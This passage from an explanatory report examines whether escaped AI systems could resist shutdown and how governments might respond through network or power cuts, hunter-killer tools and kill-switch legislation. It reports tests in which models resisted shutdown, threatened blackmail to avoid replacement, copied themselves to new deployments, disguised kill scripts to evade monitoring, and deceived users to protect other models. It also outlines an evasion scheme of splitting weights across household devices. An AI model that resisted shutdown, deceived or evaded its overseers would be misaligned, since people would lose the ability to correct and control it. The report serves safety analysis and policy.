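The clarified instructions also brought o3 and o4-mini to full compliance in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that ambiguity contributed to its failures to comply. In the first version, a third of its failures included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Failures were rarer after an advance instruction, but 89% of them included this reasoning. One of the researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end early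 might well be part of the game.

Palisade's researchers accepted that ambiguity contributed but said that the explanations they had considered, including ambiguity and survival behaviour, "can't be the whole explanation". Their clearer prompts had not ended the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those prompts in their setup and confirmed that they worked less well. In February 2026 Palisade Research described a demonstration of shutdown resistance on a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

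Rajamanoharan and Nanda have the stronger argument about motive. If a few words can raise a model's compliance from 7% to 100%, its resistance does not come from a strong drive. Palisade Research itself leans towards a similar view in places. It writes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, and that behaviour alone reveals less about motives than researchers would like.

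It is less clear how much this helps someone trying to recover from an escape. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the model still followed the dangerous reasoning that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and only gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a goal set by a user in a prompt is much safer than one a model carries from task to task, because the user can also write in the prompt that shutdown comes first.

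That reply assumes that the people who want the shutdown also write the prompt, which isn't true for an escaped copy. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each copy passed the original prompt on to the next, and a criminal is unlikely to write a prompt that puts responders first. A model that resists shutdown only to finish a task may still resist for months if the task never ends.

A thousand test runs without resistance do not prove that a model never resists shutdown. A model that resists 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000 runs. That rate would be a nuisance on a developer's server, but if 10,000 copies were running on other people's machines, about 30 would resist.

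The results of another 2025 test are harder to explain by ambiguity. Anthropic gave models fictional company emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace them and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The designers had left only two real options, blackmail or acceptance, so the rate overstates how often a model with more choices would choose blackmail. But most models still resorted to it when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

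### Told to stay online

Palisade's models only had to disable a script. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves to avoid being switched off. They ran each agent as a service on Kubernetes, a program that manages software across a group of machines and keeps the running copies of a service in a group called a *deployment*. The agent's instructions were to keep its service continuously available, but an automatic process kept shrinking its deployment to free up resources.

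Adding copies to the same deployment helped only briefly, because the process removed them too. To succeed, the agent had to notice this and create a separate deployment that the process wasn't shrinking. The table gives the share of runs in which agents started any new copy and the share in which they moved successfully.

| Model | Started new copies | Moved to a new deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
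| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 90% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | 10% |
| 14 other variants | 0–100% | 0% |

Many agents tried to copy themselves but showed poor judgement in doing so. One Qwen model kept raising its deployment back to nine copies each time the number fell. A Claude agent created a safe deployment, then built another it didn't need when it saw the old one still shrinking. Clumsy resistance like this is easy to spot, though it may use a lot of computing power before anyone stops it. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded to more than three copies in 80% of its runs.

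The study, which tested models from 2024 and 2025, is weak evidence of a wish to survive. An agent with orders to keep a service running was arguably doing its job when it moved the service, and it already had permission to create deployments, so it didn't need to break into anything. The Claude, GPT and Gemini agents also can't have copied their own weights, because their developers hold those. The result is more important as a warning about ordinary instructions. Nobody told these agents to evade a shutdown, yet seven of the 21 variants found a way around one because a manager might plausibly have wanted the service to stay up.

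Air and colleagues distinguish a model's *capability* to replicate from its *propensity* to try. They tested capability and cite two studies on propensity. In a 2025 study, over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. In a 2024 study, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced.

The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate unprompted. It also ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests to look for *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is evidence that models do not routinely plan against the people who control them. However, it only covers models released up to October 2025, and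 the institute warns that its monitor could miss sandbagging that a model doesn't write down.

### Agents that fight, make peace and protect one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a different kind of test on newer models. Researchers assigned three agents running the same Claude model to one piece of software. They told each agent to translate it into a different programming language, without mentioning the other agents. They ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

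The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Another, running on Opus 4.8, gave its kill script a new random name each time and made it look like a system health monitor to evade a command that stops programs by name.

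These are some of the tactics that would make an escaped agent hard to remove, and they appeared during an ordinary programming job. The agents used them against other agents, not against people trying to stop them. But a kill script works the same way on a responder's clean-up tool, and an agent that mistakes a rival for a saboteur could presumably mistake a responder for one too.

Most trials with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the comparison, 98% ended in a truce. In many of these truces, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised in writing and asked for a human to step in. In several trials, they held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. However, Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before agreeing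 to a truce, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

Better cooperation among AI agents could make recovery harder. Escaped copies that negotiate could divide up machines and warn each other about searches. Older models might well have fought over the same machines, which would have helped the defenders.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to preserve the other model, according to a summary by the researchers quoted in Fortune (2026), and the behaviour included deceiving users and disabling the shutdown. Fortune also reports that some inflated the other model's performance review or saved its weights.

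This matters for clean-up because responders increasingly use AI to search for copies. Hugging Face and METR both did so after the July attack, and METR's investigators worried about this kind of leniency. A model that let even one copy in a hundred pass could undo an otherwise complete search. Responders can reduce this risk by having models from different developers check the same machines, although all seven models in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study protected their peers.

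Anthropic's study also found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, which could help defenders. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. Escaped copies might likewise pick the same hiding places and file names, so defenders could test the original model to learn where to look first. Copies with different prompts and histories would vary more, so this approach would probably find many of them but not all.

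### Does resistance make an escape irreversible?

The argument that an escaped AI system will resist shutdown starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to avoid shutdown because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. On this argument, a sufficiently capable agent will succeed, and nobody will be able to undo its escape.

The first step has a simple mathematical form. Suppose an agent's goal is worth U to it if it keeps running and P if people shut it down. They shut it down with probability g if it does nothing, and with a lower probability f if it resists. Resisting gains it

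(g − f) × (U − P),

which is positive whenever U is greater than P. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version in 2024 for agents whose preferences meet six conditions.

One of these conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes and has no objection to tampering with the off switch as such. Thorstad questions how much follows from the theorem, using the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A model could likewise prefer to keep working and still stop on request, which is how Gemini behaved once its instructions were clear.

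Thorstad also argues that nobody has shown that models would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Palisade's task involved maths problems. Most of the resistance that continued after an instruction to comply came from one model, Grok 4. An agent that cares at all about human welfare would also have a strong reason to accept shutdown before a disaster. These are good objections to a general claim about AI models, but they are less reassuring once copies have escaped, because recovery can fail if a small minority of copies resist. An escape could also be irreversible without being catastrophic, as H1N1's return in 1977 more or less was.

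An agent can defeat recovery by resisting only if it has the capability to evade a serious search, a motive to keep doing so, and *persistence*, the ability to keep its machines and its purpose for months or years. Motive may be the easiest to supply, since a criminal can write it into a prompt. Capability is rising fast. There is the least evidence for persistence. In tests up to spring 2026, models were weak at stealth and at keeping their access. The experiments on resistance lasted hours at most, so they can't show whether an agent would still be evading people after half a year.

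An escaped model's persistence also depends on hardware that people own, power and repair. A virus needs people too, but it doesn't need money to keep infecting them. Suppose a large model needs 63 graphics processors and one in twenty fails each year. A cluster without spares would lose its first processor after about four months on average, and someone would have to replace it. An agent could pay a person to do this, or rent machines that a cloud company maintains, but both leave traces and depend on the person or company not finding out that the customer is an escaped AI. A small model on a home computer needs less of this help, and if its owner replaces the machine, other copies may still exist. So dependence on people is a serious weakness for the most capable escaped models and a much smaller one for the least capable.

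People could also try to change an escaped agent's incentives. Let g be the agent's chance of being shut down if it doesn't resist, f its chance if it does, U the value it places on continuing to run, and P the value it places on being shut down. If resisting also brings a loss of c, the agent has a reason to resist only when (g − f) × (U − P) is greater than c. Deterrence raises c, for instance through a credible policy of deleting copies that fight back but only storing those that surrender. Bargaining, which is impossible with a virus, raises P, perhaps through a promise to finish part of the agent's task. Suppose an agent values continued running at 10 and shutdown at 0, and resisting cuts its chance of shutdown from 90% to 30%. Before subtracting c, it gains 6 by resisting. If a deal raises the value of shutdown to 8, it gains only 1.2, and a modest risk of punishment would be enough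 to make surrender the better choice.

Whether a real agent would accept such an offer is largely guesswork. The truces among Mythos 5 agents show that a model can abandon its instructions to reach a settlement, at least with copies of itself. An agent would also have to believe the offer. In Anthropic's blackmail test, some models refused to trust the company's assurance that their replacement had the same priorities, because they couldn't verify it. Responders who want to bargain would need to build a record of keeping such promises before an escape. Rewarding surrender might also teach other agents that escaping is a way to get an offer.

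## Cutting off networks and power, and who can order it

When responders can't find each copy of an escaped AI system, they can still cut off electricity and networks. Every copy runs on a machine that needs electricity, and most copies need a network to spread. Responders don't need a list of infected machines to do this, but everyone else loses power or network access too.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures. Governments could release AI tools to fight the rogue system, shut down the internet, or explode nuclear weapons in space to burn out electronics. Vermeer chose these because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, threatens a catastrophe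 and can keep itself running without human maintainers, which no current system can do.

### Sending AI after AI

*Digital vermin*, an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would be self-copying programs that break into the same machines as the rogue AI and tie up those machines' processors with useless calculations, leaving less compute for the rogue copies. The vermin would need to change their own code fast enough to survive attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also have an off switch, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

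A *hunter/killer AI* would delete the copies it found. Its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to find computing power on stolen machines. The hunter would be hard to control, because requiring human approval for every step may make it too slow to win, but without any such checks it could escape too. Vermeer suspects that no tool can be both strong enough to win and reliably under human control.

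Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2003, when somebody released a worm called Welchia. It broke into Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw. But its search for more computers flooded networks with traffic and disrupted Air Canada's check-in system. The live virus in oral polio vaccine can likewise spread from vaccinated children to other people and immunise them, though on rare occasions it mutates back into a form that causes paralysis.

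Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures. They would also do the least damage, but they are still highly speculative.

### Shutting down the internet

Networks route traffic to one another using the *border gateway protocol*, in which each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If the large backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. A government can cut off its own country, as Egypt's did in January 2011 when it ordered internet providers to disconnect, taking nearly the whole country offline for five days. Doing this worldwide would require controlling almost all the backbone companies at the same time, and Vermeer thinks most of them are outside the United States.

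The *domain name system*, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be easier for the US government to disrupt. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day. People would then struggle to find websites, but an AI system that had saved the numerical addresses could keep using them, so the measure might well hurt the defenders more than the AI.

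Authorities could also disconnect cables and equipment. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that nobody could disconnect them all in time, but that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some of it.

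A partial shutdown could still help a great deal, depending on how it affects the defenders. In the earlier example, there are 10,000 copies, each makes 0.231 new copies a day, and defenders remove them at a rate of 0.3 a day. The table shows how long removal takes if a shutdown lowers either rate.

| Effect of the shutdown | Copying rate | Removal rate | Days until one copy is expected to remain |
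|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 0.231 | 0.3 | 134 |
| Copying halves | 0.116 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Copying and removal both halve | 0.116 | 0.15 | 267 |
| Copying stops, removal falls by two thirds | 0 | 0.1 | 92 |
| Copying stops | 0 | 0.3 | 31 |

If a shutdown halves the rate at which the AI copies itself, the time needed to remove the copies falls by more than half, but if it also halves the rate at which defenders remove them, removal takes twice as long as with no shutdown. Defenders use the internet to share information, reach infected machines and send out patches. Vermeer notes that during a shutdown they would have to organise the removal without it.

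The effect of cutting off a network also depends on how the AI system runs. A copy split across several household devices would stop working as soon as the devices lost contact with one another, and an agent that queries a model elsewhere would stop when it lost contact with the model. A complete copy on a single machine would keep running.

### A nuclear pulse from space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, which sends sudden high voltages through wires and circuits on the ground. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Vermeer considers using such pulses to wreck the computers, power lines and telecommunications that a rogue AI depends on.

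The field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which can be enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would get only 50 volts. Large data centres may have such shielding, while long power lines outside would pick up far more energy. The attack might therefore black out a country but leave many of the computers in its data centres unharmed.

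Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse. Only an actual attempt would show how much real equipment would fail.

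Even a successful electromagnetic pulse could leave people worse off. If the rogue AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover sooner than the people who had destroyed their own power and communications. Other nuclear states would see American warheads exploding overhead and might assume a war had begun. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option and would keep it as a last resort, after AI tools and an internet shutdown.

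Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is reliable, so prevention matters most. He is this pessimistic partly because he studied only what one country could do worldwide at short notice. He left out cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks that would probably be better where authorities know their targets. It might be enough for a model too large to run anywhere else.

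### Containment first, then neutralization

Vermeer's paper offers little help in deciding when to use such measures or when to end them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a framework for both decisions. The response always begins with containment, which cuts the system off from what it needs. This may include data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Neutralization follows while those restrictions are still in place.

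The right kind of containment depends on whether anything is resisting it. In an accidental loss of control, nothing is trying to escape. For example, many AI agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a financial market before anyone can step in. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. American stock exchanges have one that halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. If the breaker fails, the system should be left disconnected.

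An adversarial system adapts to what responders do, so a quick reset would only give it another chance. Against such a system, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

| Class | Steps against an adversarial system | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints |
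| 1: serious restrictions | Dividing or shutting networks, denying compute, international action | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, compute controls |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

The scheme's weak point is that responders may not know which kind of system they face. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI in effect used a circuit breaker by taking the abused software service offline, but its agents found another way out soon after testing resumed. The agents had no plan to escape human control, yet they adapted as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds apart during an incident.

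If containment is lifted too early, whatever has survived starts spreading again as it did before. Suppose a network shutdown stops all copying, and defenders remove 99% of 10,000 copies of an AI system before public pressure forces them to reconnect. If the remaining 100 double every three days, there are 10,000 again after 20 days.

Lockdowns have the same weakness, but health officials benefit from waiting because most infections end on their own. A stored copy of an AI model, however, is as usable after a year of isolation as on the first day.

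Gruetzemacher describes how an adversarial system could exploit the lifting of restrictions. Before it is contained, the system splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that restrictions are ending, it reassembles the model and restarts it. The new copy may have learned from the failed attempt. No model is known to have done this, and it would require breaking into a great many devices, but responders would have to rule it out before reconnecting them.

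They could restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks, or restore electricity while keeping networks off. They could also replace the affected hardware or keep some restrictions permanently. Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer tools would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because these tools can't cut off a system's resources at once.

### An attack of unknown origin

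Officials would probably have to choose a response before they knew what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND tested this, starting in spring 2025. Each lasted about two hours and had different participants, who played the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

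In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

Participants wanted to respond very differently depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to answer it by moving forces to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw no way to prepare for a fight with China and work closely with it at the same time.

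Some steps made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of military and essential civilian systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But participants in all four exercises questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown. They didn't know which systems to unplug first or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. One group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to give the orders.

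Some of them thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared the public would destroy equipment needed for recovery.

The exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is or how well a prepared government would do, because the designers decided in advance that the agents would spread widely and gave participants no time to prepare. The finding about attribution is better supported, because real incidents have raised the same problem. In July 2026, Hugging Face locked out its attackers a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's agents. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a run of outages that November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which the administration said were unconnected. If officials had mistaken them for an AI attack and shut down networks, they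 would have caused a much larger outage.

### Who can order a shutdown

Public health officials have much clearer authority. American states can quarantine people, and federal law lets the CDC detain travellers who may carry certain listed diseases. The agencies have also practised using these powers. Officials in Toronto had similar powers during the SARS outbreak but seldom needed them.

The *International Health Regulations*, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it can't punish a government that hides an outbreak or ignores its advice. It can also be slow, as in 2014, when it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. It declared one over COVID-19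 on 30 January 2020, and many governments then did little for weeks. The United States, long WHO's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026.

No comparable treaty covers escaped AI systems, and by early December 2026 Congress had not given any official a specific power to order one shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a power on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

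The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary could act after any of these events:

- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms
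- a loss-of-control scenario, which can mean any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend

The last definition is so broad that it might include a coding agent that ignores an instruction, although any order would have to be proportionate. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need them, but keeping them would leave the original available to run again.

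The bill might not have applied to the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also being sold to the public. Congress could settle the question by covering any test in which a system reaches machines outside the test environment.

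Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 24 hours for governments under the health regulations. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give them seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Even seven days is far too long for copies that multiply in hours or days.

A shutdown order would also apply only to systems the company still controls, which are the easiest to shut down. The bill doesn't authorize anyone to cut off networks or electricity when copies are elsewhere.

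In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects might be better then, since Democrats had won both chambers and Lieu was about to join the House leadership. Giella notes that President Trump had threatened to veto Democratic legislation, but that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

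Other powers exist, but lawmakers wrote most of them for different purposes:

- Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine it for refusing.
- A wartime provision of American communications law lets the president close communication facilities when there is a war or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far it extends to the internet.
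- A Texas law of 2025 requires large new data centres to be ready to go off the grid in a power emergency.
- US officials have used export controls to restrict the distribution of some models, according to Primetel's *Lawmakers propose federal AI kill switch*, a brief item from a Cypriot telecom company. Such limits don't stop a model that is already running.

A June 2026 executive order also told federal agencies to create a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Lieu's office said in August that the government had not published its wording. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order an AI shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

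### The cost to everyone else

The COVID-19 lockdowns were extremely disruptive. Britain's economy shrank by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, and children missed months of school. But electricity and communications kept working, so many people could work from home, shops could take card payments, doctors could see patients by video, and scientists could share data on the virus. Governments could also exempt nurses and food suppliers from the restrictions.

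A network shutdown would take away much of what made lockdown bearable. In July 2022 a fault at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. Other networks were still working, which would not be true in a general shutdown. Exemptions would also be harder to grant, because a hospital's internet connection could also carry a copy of the AI.

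Losing power is worse. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than four million homes and businesses in Texas without electricity, many of them for days. State officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. A prolonged national blackout would also stop water pumps, fuel stations and refrigeration, and engineers would have to restart the grid while telephone networks were failing. Gruetzemacher expects that his most severe measures could affect billions of people through loss of food, water and medical care.

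He therefore proposes that officials use a measure only when the harm from the incident is at least comparable to the harm from the measure itself. Uncertainty makes this standard harder to meet. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, q the probability that the measure would stop it, L the harm it would then prevent and C the harm the measure causes. Ordering it makes sense only if

p × q × L > C.

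Suppose cutting a country's power would kill 10,000 people, and the catastrophe would kill a million. To expect the cut to save more lives than it takes, officials need to be just over 1% sure that the threat is real if the cut has a 90% chance of working, and more than 10% sure if it has a 10% chance. Vermeer's doubts about whether these measures would work are therefore also a reason to demand better evidence of the threat before using them.

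Preparation can lower C. Gruetzemacher recommends backup power, secure supplies of medicine and plans for feeding people without normal supply chains. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown their country could survive, and the threat of a shutdown might deter an AI system that could foresee it. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their findings, however.
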